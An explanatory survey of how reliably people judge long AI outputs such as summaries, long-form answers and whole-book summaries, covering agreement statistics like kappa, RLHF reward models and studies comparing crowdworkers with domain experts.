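# How reliably people judge long AI outputs as a whole

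## Overall scores and how their reliability is measured

AI systems now write research reports, summaries of whole books and working programs, and the people who build or study these systems need to tell good outputs from bad ones. A common method is the whole-output judgment, also called holistic judgment. A person reads an entire output and gives it one score, or reads two outputs and picks the better one, without marking their parts or qualities separately. Researchers use these judgments to rank systems, and developers use them to train models. Both uses assume that the judgments are reliable, but "reliable" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

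### What a rater does

A Likert rating is a score on a short fixed scale, usually with a description attached to some of the points. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI project, used hired labelers to score summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7. For overall quality, a 1 meant a terrible summary, a 4 an acceptable one with a lot of room for improvement, and a 7 an excellent one. Under the instructions, the overall score could reflect accuracy, coverage, coherence and anything else the labeler thought important, and each labeler decided how to combine these into one number.

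A pairwise preference is a rater's choice of the better of two outputs, sometimes with a tie allowed. In the same project, labelers first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post might miss. Then they compared the two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. Other projects use five points or eight (an even number rules out ties). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the winner.

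Researchers compare systems by averaging judgments over many outputs. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labelers preferred a model's summary of a post to one written by the post's author. Labelers preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a small model trained on human preferences, and 43% of the time for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Researchers still use this method. *CompareDR* (2026) ranks nine systems that write research reports by comparing their reports in pairs across 40 queries. An automatic judge makes the comparisons and is checked against human preferences on 80 pairs.

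Training takes another step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, so that its numbers predict human judgments. For two outputs A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two outputs have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the output with the higher reward about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Only the gap matters, so nobody has to say how good an output is in absolute terms. Training adjusts the reward model to put more probability on the choices people made. The developers then train the writing model to produce outputs that get a high reward. In Stiennon and colleagues' setup, the writing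 model received one reward for the entire summary, with no indication of which sentences had raised or lowered it.

The reward model therefore learns whatever labelers tend to like, including their mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that labelers may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

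### Agreement is not accuracy

People who call these judgments reliable may mean that different raters give the same verdict, that the verdicts are right, or that the average over many outputs ranks the better system first. Inter-annotator agreement, which is how often or how closely different raters' judgments of the same item match, directly measures only the first. Agreement is also the easiest of the three to measure, because it requires only a second rater.

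Measuring accuracy requires an outside standard. For a summary, the standard may be faithfulness, meaning that the source supports every claim in the summary. For a research report, it may be factuality, meaning that the claims are true. These can differ, because a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. For a program, the standard may be whether the code does what it should. Some qualities, such as charm, may have no standard beyond readers' opinions.

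Suppose two raters each decide whether ten summaries are faithful, and both go by how well the summary reads.

| Summaries | Number | Both raters' verdict | Verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and faithful | 2 | Accept | Yes |
| Fluent, with an invented fact | 3 | Accept | No |
| Clumsy but faithful | 3 | Reject | No |
| Clumsy, with an invented fact | 2 | Reject | Yes |

The raters agree on all ten summaries but are right about only four. They accept three of the five unfaithful summaries, so their false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct) is 60%. Adding a third rater with the same habit would not change these results. Something similar happened with readers of story summaries, a case discussed later.

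### Correcting for chance

Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs, so a raw agreement rate means little until one knows what luck would give. Kappa is the usual correction:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 0 means raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Suppose two raters agree on 73 of 100 pairs, and each picks output A half the time. By chance, they would both pick A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both pick B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

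Kappa depends heavily on how often raters use each label. If both raters pick A 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the same 73 matches give a kappa of only about 0.16. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) contains an extreme case in which three expert annotators agreed 92.6% of the time but kappa was 0.067, because they marked almost everything correct. Both figures are valid, since the annotators nearly always agreed but there was very little evidence that they could pick out the same rare errors.

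Likert ratings need a further adjustment because a 5 against a 6 is a milder disagreement than a 1 against a 7. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and other versions handle more than two raters. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews these measures and cautions against the customary labels for ranges of kappa ("fair", "moderate", "substantial"), because researchers dispute the thresholds and scores from different measures and tasks are often not comparable. A kappa of 0.46 is conventionally called moderate, but whether it is good enough depends on how the ratings will be used.

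### How much raters agree

The 73% in the example comes from Stiennon and colleagues and is a useful historical baseline. Their labelers agreed with one another on 73% of the comparisons behind the main results and on 72% of those in the data that trained the reward model. Agreement ranged from about 65% among the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained model, to about 85% among the best labelers on the easiest. The researchers agreed with one another no more often, at 73% on one shared subset, but reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

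These are fairly favorable conditions, since the labelers had detailed instructions, a chat room for questions and regular feedback, and the researchers kept only labelers who agreed with them often enough. The figures for agreement with researchers also leave out any comparison where either side expressed indifference. When a pair has a right answer and two raters disagree, one of them must be wrong, so 73% agreement, or 27% disagreement, means an average error rate of at least 13.5%. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, each rater is right about 84% of the time. If they share errors, as in the table above, accuracy can be far lower.

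Using more raters reduces the effect of errors that raters make independently. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but it could not reveal errors that labelers and researchers shared.

Raters also sometimes change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and chose the same side on 51 of them, or 68%. The scale had an "about the same" option, so this figure is hard to compare with 73%, but it suggests that such changes account for a fair part of the noise.

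Annotators also often disagree on Likert scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators scored answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using written criteria and a reference answer. They gave identical scores 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. They mostly agreed on which answers were poor but disagreed on which were good. This makes strong systems harder to compare, because their outputs are mostly good.

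### When averages rank systems correctly

Noisy raters can still produce a correct ranking. Suppose system A is better than system B on 60% of prompts, and raters identify the better output 84% of the time, whichever system wrote it. Then A wins 0.60 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.16 = 56.8% of the votes, so the rating errors shrink A's lead but don't reverse it. B would still come out ahead about 7% of the time with 100 prompts and one vote on each, but almost never with 1,000 prompts. How researchers assign items to raters also matters, and *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) studies which arrangements make a repeated study likely to give the same ranking.

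Judges can be unreliable on single outputs even when their average scores closely match those of experts. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a test for systems that write illustrated research reports, compared automatic judges with the majority preference of three experts. A simple judge agreed with the experts on only 61.2% of report pairs, yet its average scores for systems had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs. A more elaborate judge agreed on 73.5% of pairs, and its correlation was 0.96. The correlations alone would make the two judges look nearly equal. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that overall preferences are better suited to comparing systems than to judging single reports.

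Averaging over more items does not remove a bias toward one system's style. For example, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a public machine translation competition in which crowd workers had scored Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 100. The crowd's average scores ranked a human translator's work last of nine entrants. When professional translators marked every error and its severity, the same translations ranked second of ten, behind only another human's.

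Marking errors one at a time is a form of decomposed feedback, meaning separate judgments on parts of an output or on separate criteria, which researchers may then combine. Another form is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a rater applies one by one. Most of the correction to the ranking seems to have come from changing who judged rather than from decomposing the judgment. Freitag and colleagues also had professionals give each passage a single score from 0 to 6, and those scores again ranked the two human translations highest. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked the disputed human translation seventh of ten.

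### What length changes

The summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' project had fewer than 48 tokens (a few dozen words), and the posts were also short, so a labeler could read everything and check every statement. This is harder with a long output, partly because it contains more claims. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, a summary with three claims is free of error 94% of the time, while a report with a hundred claims is free of error only 13% of the time. If one of those hundred claims is false, a rater who has time to check only ten at random will miss it 90% of the time.

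Raters also have more source material to search. They can check a sentence about a Reddit post at a glance, but a sentence about a novel may depend on any of several hundred pages, and one in a research report may depend on a paper the rater has never opened. Omissions are harder to catch, because a rater must know the whole source to notice that something important is missing. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports, without being told to verify the citations.

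Finally, a rater of a long output has more qualities to weigh against one another, which is hard even with short summaries. In one comparison from Stiennon and colleagues, about a post by an anxious bride, one summary covered the situation but got a detail wrong, and the other was accurate but missed the main point. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. A long report can be thorough in one section, wrong in another and badly organized throughout, and the rater has to combine all of this into a single preference.

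Agreement between judges does not necessarily fall as outputs get longer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences on 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.428), almost exactly the rate for Reddit summaries, and were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. The comparison with Reddit summaries is loose, because the experts all had at least a master's degree and the pairs were deliberately close in quality. Lv and colleagues had removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them, so the experts' agreement gives little idea of how many errors they would have caught. Two readers who skim a report for structure and apparent depth may agree as often as two who check it line by line.

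The 71.4% seems too low to be a practical ceiling for any model trained on these preferences, though Lv and colleagues treat it as one. Their final label is the majority choice of three experts, and a model can match a majority more often than individual experts match each other. The better automatic judge in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* did so, with 73.5% against the experts' 69.8%.

### What studies leave out

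Readers of a published evaluation can weigh all this only if they know who judged the outputs and how, which they often don't. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 and found 1,891 that used people to evaluate long-form text. They reviewed 284 of these by hand and used a language model to extract details from the rest. In the hand review, they checked for 20 items that a paper could report and gave credit for even the briefest mention.

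| Item | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 46% |
| How the authors resolved disagreements | 31% |
| Where the raters came from (recruitment platform) | 35% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Standard error, confidence interval or similar | 10% |

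The median paper reported 7 of the 20 items. Mei and colleagues expect most papers to report 15 or 16, since not every item applies to every study, but only five reported more than 13. Where papers gave numbers, the typical evaluation had three raters and 170 outputs. No paper used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many outputs a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

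The survey measured agreement between its coders on five papers and reports it as 81% on yes-or-no questions in one place and 73% in another, so small differences between rows of the table deserve little weight. The large gaps are probably real, and a separate audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), also found that papers give incomplete information about raters' training, qualifications and pay, and about how disagreement was handled.

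More text-generation papers in 2025 used a language model as judge than used human evaluation, according to *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026). The gaps still matter with automatic judges, because researchers commonly validate such a judge by its agreement with human raters. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used human judgments for this validation.

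## Long answers judged by crowdworkers and by experts

The labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' project could check each summary against a short post. Someone who judges an answer to "What causes the trail behind jets at high altitude?" has no such source and must know the subject or look it up. Researchers call the task of answering such questions long-form question answering, although the answers are usually only a paragraph or two. Many of the questions come from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things.

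### Volunteers outside their subject

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages and wrote answers of about 187 words. They asked 20 volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, to compare pairs of answers. The main task was to choose which answer better addressed the question, or declare a tie. Volunteers could use search engines, preferably only to consult Wikipedia.

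In interviews afterwards, volunteers said they often didn't know the technical topics and so found it hard to tell whether an answer was correct. They thought experts would judge this better. They also found the length taxing, especially when an answer was right in one part and contradicted or repeated itself in another. They reported spending about two minutes on each pair of answers. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading two of the system's answers takes about a minute and a half, which leaves about half a minute for checking.

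The volunteers could still see large differences. In one test they preferred the human-written answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. They reported that both answers were often fluent but that one eventually veered off topic, which a reader can notice without knowing the subject.

In a harder comparison, volunteers chose between the system's normal answers and answers it wrote after the researchers had replaced the retrieved passages with random ones. They preferred the normal answers 40% of the time and the others 33%. With a different setting for how varied the system's wording was, they preferred the answers based on random passages, 37% to 31%. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the system was not really using what it retrieved, and their measurements of word overlap support this. The votes alone are weaker evidence, because volunteers who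 couldn't judge accuracy might have split about evenly even if relevant passages had made the answers more accurate.

### Crowdworkers with the sources in front of them

One remedy is to give raters the evidence, as OpenAI researchers did in 2021 with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they had trained to search the web and write answers with references. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. Crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks, compared two answers and could look at a set of evidence documents. They followed detailed instructions through intermediate steps before giving an overall rating of how useful each answer would be to the person who asked. Rating coherence and factuality separately and writing a justification were optional.

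The factuality rating measured whether the documents supported the answer, not whether the answer was true. This let raters catch some errors without knowing the field. For example, one crowdworker noticed that an answer called pi bonds the weakest chemical bonds, when its sources said only that they were weaker than sigma bonds.

But such differences rarely decided the comparison. In Xu and colleagues' counts for pairs of one WebGPT answer and one human-written answer, raters compared 590 pairs on factuality and called 441 (75%) a tie. On overall usefulness, they called only 124 of 761 pairs (16%) a tie. So when raters preferred one answer overall, at least three-quarters of the time they had recorded no difference in factual support. Both answers may usually have been well supported, or raters may have missed unsupported claims.

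Most WebGPT comparisons had only one rater. On a subset with more than one, raters agreed 73% of the time, the same rate as for Reddit summaries.

### Experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues wanted raters who could judge correctness for themselves. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, and required at least a bachelor's degree in the field. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial, and 13 qualified and wanted to continue. These experts judged 140 pairs of answers to recent Reddit questions, 20 pairs in each of seven fields. Each expert judged all 20 pairs in their field, for a total of 260 judgments. The researchers paired a popular human answer with one by GPT-3 in 75 cases and with a less popular human answer in the other 65. The experts had to pick the better answer, with no option of a tie, and write a paragraph explaining why. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on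 each question, though the answers averaged about 100 words.

| Field | Experts | Kappa | Share of choices for GPT-3 over a popular human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 0.52 | 53% |
| Physics | 2 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Chemistry | 1 | none | 50% |
| Economics | 2 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Law | 1 | none | 90% |
| Technology | 1 | none | 60% |
| History | 3 | 0.65 | 24% |

Three fields, including chemistry and law, had only one expert each, so agreement between experts could not be measured there. The other kappas are each based on 20 pairs, which is too few to rank the fields. If experts chose the first and second answers about equally often, a kappa of 0.50 in physics means that the two experts agreed on 15 of the 20 pairs, and 0.40 in economics means that they agreed on 14. The margin of error on the economics kappa is about 0.4 in either direction.

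History has the highest kappa, perhaps because its pairs were easier to judge. In pairs comparing a historian's answer with GPT-3's, the historian's averaged 356 words and GPT-3's about 85. Hwang and colleagues found that experts ranking research reports agree more when the systems differ clearly in quality, and the same probably applies here.

Small samples also affect the paper's best-known result, that experts preferred GPT-3's answers 61.8% of the time. This figure averages the seven percentages in the table, so ten judgments from one law expert count as much as 45 from three historians. Counting each judgment equally gives about 54%.

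Across the fields with more than one expert, two experts made the same choice about 80% of the time. This is higher than the 73% for WebGPT's crowdworkers, but the questions and answers were different, and the rules on ties may account for some of the gap.

### What each group gave as reasons

To find out what drove these choices, Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 50 justifications from the experts and 50 from WebGPT's crowdworkers, all for comparisons between a model's answer and a human's. They coded each justification for nine qualities and marked which of these had decided the choice.

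Experts mentioned factuality in 36 justifications and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness, or covering everything the question calls for, was decisive for experts 12 times and for crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers were much more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the field. Both groups named ease of understanding as decisive more often than any other factor, and they did so equally often.

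Xu and colleagues conclude that experts judge factuality better than crowdworkers. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two groups judged different questions and different models. Crowdworkers saw answers by WebGPT, which had searched the web, while experts saw answers by an ordinary GPT-3, which had not, so the experts may have had more errors to mention. The experts' form also asked them to quote and explain any factual errors, link to a source if possible, and note any part of the question that an answer had missed. The crowdworkers' justifications were optional and ran to about 46 words, against 174 for the experts, which left less room to mention anything. Chance could easily produce the 12 to 6 gap in completeness in samples of this size.

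A rater who mentioned factuality may still have been wrong about the facts. Nobody checked the experts' objections against an independent list of errors, so the study has no false positive rate for either group.

### Differing values or missed errors

Xu and colleagues argue that two experts can disagree and both be judging well, because an answer has many qualities and how much each should count is subjective. One expert may put accuracy first and another clarity. Xu and colleagues conclude that a single overall score is not meaningful and that researchers should rate each quality separately.

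There is another possible explanation, which is that one expert noticed an error and the other did not. Votes alone cannot separate the two. Suppose each rater scores the answers on accuracy and clarity and gives accuracy a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The rater prefers answer A when

$$w \times (\text{A's lead in accuracy}) + (1 - w) \times (\text{A's lead in clarity}) > 0$$

Suppose answer A is 2 points more accurate than answer B, and B is 2 points clearer. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of $w = 0.6$ and clarity the remaining 0.4 gets 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and picks A. A rater with $w = 0.4$ gets 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and picks B. They agree about the answers and differ only in values. Now suppose both raters have $w = 0.6$, but the second misses an error in B and thinks the answers are equally accurate. That rater gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 and picks B. The votes are the same as before, but the disagreement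 now comes from a mistake that someone could correct.

If raters disagree because their values differ, a developer has to decide whose values to follow, and more careful reading won't help. If they disagree because some of them miss errors, more time, better sources or more knowledgeable raters should help, and treating the disagreement as a matter of taste would hide those errors.

The examples in the paper suggest that both things happen, sometimes in the same pair. One physics question was how a speaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. Answer B compared sound to ocean waves that meet and combine into a new pattern. One expert liked this comparison and chose B. The other chose A for accuracy, objecting that ocean waves are transverse (the water moves up and down) while sound waves are longitudinal (the air moves back and forth). Xu and colleagues present this as two experts valuing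 different things. But the objection is a claim about physics, and it is weak because water at the surface moves both up and down and back and forth, and waves of either kind add together as the analogy describes. The experts might have agreed if the one who chose A had considered this.

Two experts can also miss the same error. A biology question asked how a sperm comes to carry an X or a Y chromosome, and both experts chose answer A. One liked its example. The other complained that B failed to distinguish between men and women, but A, as printed in the paper, gets this difference wrong by giving both an XY pair, when women normally have two X chromosomes. The paper prints only parts of the experts' comments, and neither part mentions the mistake. It may be a slip by the answer's author, and A may still be the better answer, but a reader could not tell from the experts' agreement that A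 contains an error.

A third case, which Xu and colleagues use to illustrate how experts value completeness, involves only one expert. The expert preferred GPT-3's explanation of baldness as more complete because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes. The environmental cause was that hair on the sides of the head gets less sun, but sun exposure is not an established cause of ordinary male baldness, so the expert may have given credit for an error.

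A few experiments could separate the explanations. Researchers could ask for separate ratings of accuracy and clarity before the overall choice. If two raters give matching ratings but choose different answers, they are weighing accuracy and clarity differently, whereas if they disagree about whether a claim is true, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers could also show each rater the errors the other found, once a third expert has confirmed them. A rater who then switches had probably missed something, and one who accepts the error but doesn't switch probably cares more about other qualities. Some people will switch just because a colleague objected, so the test should include a few trivial objections to measure that effect. Planting errors would be the most direct check, because researchers would know which errors the raters should find.

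Existing evidence is less direct. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed far more often on comparisons they had discussed, so much of their disagreement was probably not a fixed difference in taste. But discussion may have led them to agree on how to weigh different qualities, as well as pointing out what each person had overlooked.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how people read two responses before choosing one. Raters who reread passages tended to agree more, while longer and more circular paths through the text were associated with disagreement. Reading less of a response was not associated with more disagreement, so incomplete reading doesn't seem to explain why these raters differed, though it could still explain errors they shared.

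### Comparing answers with a reference

If differing values cause most disagreement, giving raters a common standard should remove most of it. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this, although its purpose was to test automatic judges. It has 1,618 questions, each with a reference answer, and 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese. The Chinese questions come from practice papers for university and postgraduate entrance exams, with references by teachers and professors. The English questions come from Reddit's Explain Like I'm Five, and the reference is the top-ranked answer, provided that two annotators accepted it as valid.

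Raters first list the pieces of information in the reference that the question calls for. They then note whether each piece is correct, wrong, or missing in each of the two answers. Finally, they choose the answer that covers the list more fully or more accurately, or declare a tie. The instructions rule out fluency as a main criterion. A comparison takes about seven minutes. This is partly decomposed feedback, since raters check the answers piece by piece before giving an overall verdict.

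Two raters judged each pair independently, with a kappa of about 0.65. That equals the highest of Xu and colleagues' four kappas and exceeds the other three, which fits the idea that a shared standard helps. But the raters still disagreed a good deal, even though they had the same criteria and reference and had practiced until they reached 90% consistency on a trial set. Differences in taste for clear or lively writing can't easily explain this. Some of the disagreement must come from misreading, different views of which points matter most, or different thresholds for a tie. The comparison with the earlier kappas is only rough, because Fan and colleagues also chose pairs that were close in quality, which tends to lower agreement.

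One of their examples shows that a reference answer doesn't always settle how much each point should count. The question was how police find a fugitive, and the reference listed four methods: checking the homes of people the fugitive relies on, alerting the local news, scanning license plates, and using social media. One answer covered public appeals and cameras, and the other covered family, friends and social media. By a rough count, each matches two of the four points. GPT-4o, as the automatic judge, preferred the first answer. The paper counts this as an error on the grounds that GPT-4o gave too much weight to unimportant points. Two people could easily disagree in the same way about which points matter more.

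The paper also reports a "human baseline". Three further annotators, all with doctorates, judged pairs by the same procedure. On average, their verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 76.5% of the time for the Chinese questions and 83.3% for the English ones, which averages to 79.9% across the two languages. The paper calls this accuracy, but it measures agreement with the earlier raters rather than with an independent standard of truth.

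With three possible verdicts, a kappa of 0.65 corresponds to raw agreement of about 77% if raters use all three equally often, and about 82% if they rarely declare a tie. The annotators with doctorates therefore matched the labels about as well as the original raters probably matched each other, which is roughly what one would expect from any additional rater. When all raters work from the same reference, a doctorate may add little. The quality of the judgments then depends heavily on the reference, and an answer may get no credit for a true and useful point that the reference omits.

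The automatic judges did worse. GPT-5, the best single model in the test, matched the labels 62.5% of the time. This result probably exaggerates how much better people judge, because the original raters had a detailed procedure and practice in applying it, while the models had a short prompt. It also doesn't measure how consistent people are. The models rarely declared a tie, and GPT-4o did so on only 9% of the English pairs that people had called equal. None of these models is still current.

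Students or Reddit users wrote some of the answers, and two weak models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, wrote the rest. Fan and colleagues avoided stronger models because annotators would have found their answers much harder to tell apart, which would have raised the cost. Human agreement on answers from today's systems could well be lower than these figures.

### A million preferences, mostly from votes

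*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) filters and combines existing data into a much larger collection of 1.3 million human preferences on about 300,000 questions, but it doesn't settle how consistent people are. Some of the preferences come from people who compared two answers, including the WebGPT raters and Xu and colleagues' experts. Those sources held only about 53,000 comparisons before filtering, so at least 95% of the preferences must come from the third source, which draws on votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange.

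When votes are turned into preferences, a comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has a higher score, since it had less time to collect votes. No one needs to have read both comments, let alone compared them. A score pools many people's votes, which reduces the effect of individual carelessness but not of a popular misconception.

In Xu and colleagues' study, experts who compared two human answers to the same question chose the one with more votes about 64% of the time, counting each judgment equally. Two experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time across all pairs. The rule about timing may make votes a somewhat better guide than the 64% figure suggests, but they can't replace a knowledgeable reader's judgment.

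Jahan and colleagues do not report how often people agree on these preferences. The two agreement scores they give, 0.65 and 0.55, are for judging whether a question counts as long-form.

Their main experiment tested which qualities predict the preferred answer. Automatic tools scored about 5,000 pairs of answers on nine features: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. A simple statistical model learned a weight for each feature and predicted the human choice 68.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o, which judged the answers directly. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), while factuality had almost none (0.05).

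The small weight on factuality doesn't show that people care less about facts than the experts, who mentioned them often. The weights apply to scores from automatic tools, and a tool that measures factuality poorly will get a small weight however much people care about it. The features also overlap. Relevance has a weight of −0.31, but people probably don't dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long-winded answers scored high on relevance and then lost. Xu and colleagues' experts, by contrast, chose the longer answer 68% of the time, and the effect of length needs separate treatment.

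The 69% is also hard to interpret without a figure for human agreement. The automatic judges are poor if people would agree on 95% of these pairs, but they may be about as good as another person if people would agree on only 70%.

The paper tests whether automatic judges are consistent. A judge who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and preferring C to A creates a cycle. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of the cases tested, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. There is no matching figure for people, and one can't be calculated from the vote data. The preferred comment is always the one with the higher score, so these preferences would contain no cycles however inconsistent the voters were.

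## Summaries of whole books

A rater can look up a disputed fact about jet trails in a few minutes, but can check a one-page summary of an unfamiliar novel only against the novel itself. The summary alone doesn't reveal that it omits a plotline, or that it says a woman leaves her husband when in fact he leaves her. A rater who reads the book first can catch both errors, but this takes a working day or more, and much of the research on book summaries tries to avoid spending that time.

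### Judging one step at a time

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels. The OpenAI team, which overlapped with Stiennon and colleagues' team, chose novels as a test case for a broader problem: how people can train a model on tasks that take too long, or too much expertise, for them to judge directly. The method is recursive, meaning that the model summarizes its own summaries:

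1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (a page or two).
2. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees as many summaries of earlier passages as will fit, so that it knows the story so far.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarizes the result. This leaves about 20 summaries for the whole book.
4. The program joins up to eight of those at a time and the model summarizes again, until only one summary remains. A typical book needs four rounds in all.

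People give feedback on one step at a time. A rater reads the input to that step and picks the better of two candidate summaries, and a reward model learns from these choices. The input is a passage from the book in the first round and a series of model-written summaries in later rounds. The instructions tell raters to judge each candidate only against this input, not against the part of the book it covers, so nobody has to read the whole book.

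Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarize it, but only 10 to 15 minutes to complete a single step of the recursive method, including reading. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate that collecting whole-book data without the recursion would take over 50 times more labeler time per data point. In the time labelers spent giving 100,000 pieces of feedback, they could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books.

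The estimate assumes one summary per reading. As the paper acknowledges, someone who has read a book can work on several summaries of it, which reduces the reading needed per summary. The team found it difficult to get people to write several distinct summaries of the same book. Rating several is much easier, and the team tested the finished system that way.

### Two readers for each of forty books

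Wu and colleagues tested their models on the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to the book review site Goodreads. None of these had been available when GPT-3 was trained. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated each other's and the models' from 1 to 7. There were six models, covering two sizes and three kinds of training, and each wrote three summaries per book, for a total of at least 18. If a labeler rated 18 summaries, the 12 hours of reading came to 40 minutes per rating.

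The best model's summaries scored a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time. Summaries written by people scored much higher on average.

The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on the relative quality of the models' summaries, which is a kappa of about 0.6 if chance agreement was 50%. Although they were judging whole summaries of a very long source, they agreed somewhat more often than the labelers who compared summaries of Reddit posts (73%). So people's overall judgments of long material can be reliable, at least in the sense that two people reach the same verdict.

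The 80% agreement was measured under unusually good conditions, though. Both readers had read the entire book and had just written a summary of it, which forces a person to decide what matters in the story. The summaries also differed a lot in quality. One model was about 30 times larger than the other, and some models had learned only to imitate human summaries while others had also trained on human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers also agreed more often on easier comparisons. The 80% figure includes both easy and hard comparisons, and agreement was probably lower on two summaries by the same strong model.

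The 80% also doesn't measure how many errors the readers caught, because nobody compiled a list of the false statements in each summary.

### Errors that build up between steps

Whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than the outputs of any single step. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, because the final summary contains the errors from every level. Suppose a fact has a 95% chance of passing correctly through each of four levels. Raters who check one level at a time will find that 95% of such facts are right, but only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, will still be right at the end.

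Raters also apply different standards in the two kinds of rating. If the summary of a passage leaves out an important clue, a rater at the next level never sees the clue and can't penalize its absence, but someone who has read the whole book can. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from earlier omissions that later raters couldn't notice.

An example from *Pride and Prejudice* shows how a false statement can reach the finished summary even if every rater follows the instructions perfectly. In one passage, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance, but the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage", and a careful rater who saw only that passage could reasonably accept this. The mistake is harder to correct at the next level, because the input now mentions marriage. By the rater's instructions, a summary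 that repeats the proposal is accurate, and one that mentions the dance instead should lose marks for contradicting its input.

The instructions asked for a note in brackets, such as "[maybe]", on uncertain points, but this helps only if someone notices the ambiguity. Earlier summaries help when the explanation came earlier in the book, but not when it comes later.

Some important material may be spread too thinly for any single summarizing step to keep it. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds slowly through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Similarly, a detail in a mystery may matter only because of what happens 200 pages later. More careful raters would not solve this, because leaving out such details looks like good summarizing at the step where it happens.

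The researchers considered letting raters consult the original text when the summaries they were given were confusing or contradictory. They liked the idea but did not try it, partly because their models could take in only about 2,000 tokens at once and partly because it would have made the raters' task harder. It might have made the ratings more consistent as well as more accurate. Raters agreed less often when they found the input summaries less coherent, so poor summaries at the lower levels made the feedback at higher levels noisier.

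### Readers who already knew the book

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) obtained informed raters more cheaply by using people who had already read the books for pleasure. The team recruited 14 native English speakers through Upwork, asked which recent books they had read, and bought copies of 26 of those books. Nearly all were novels from 2023 or early 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them or any summary of them in training.

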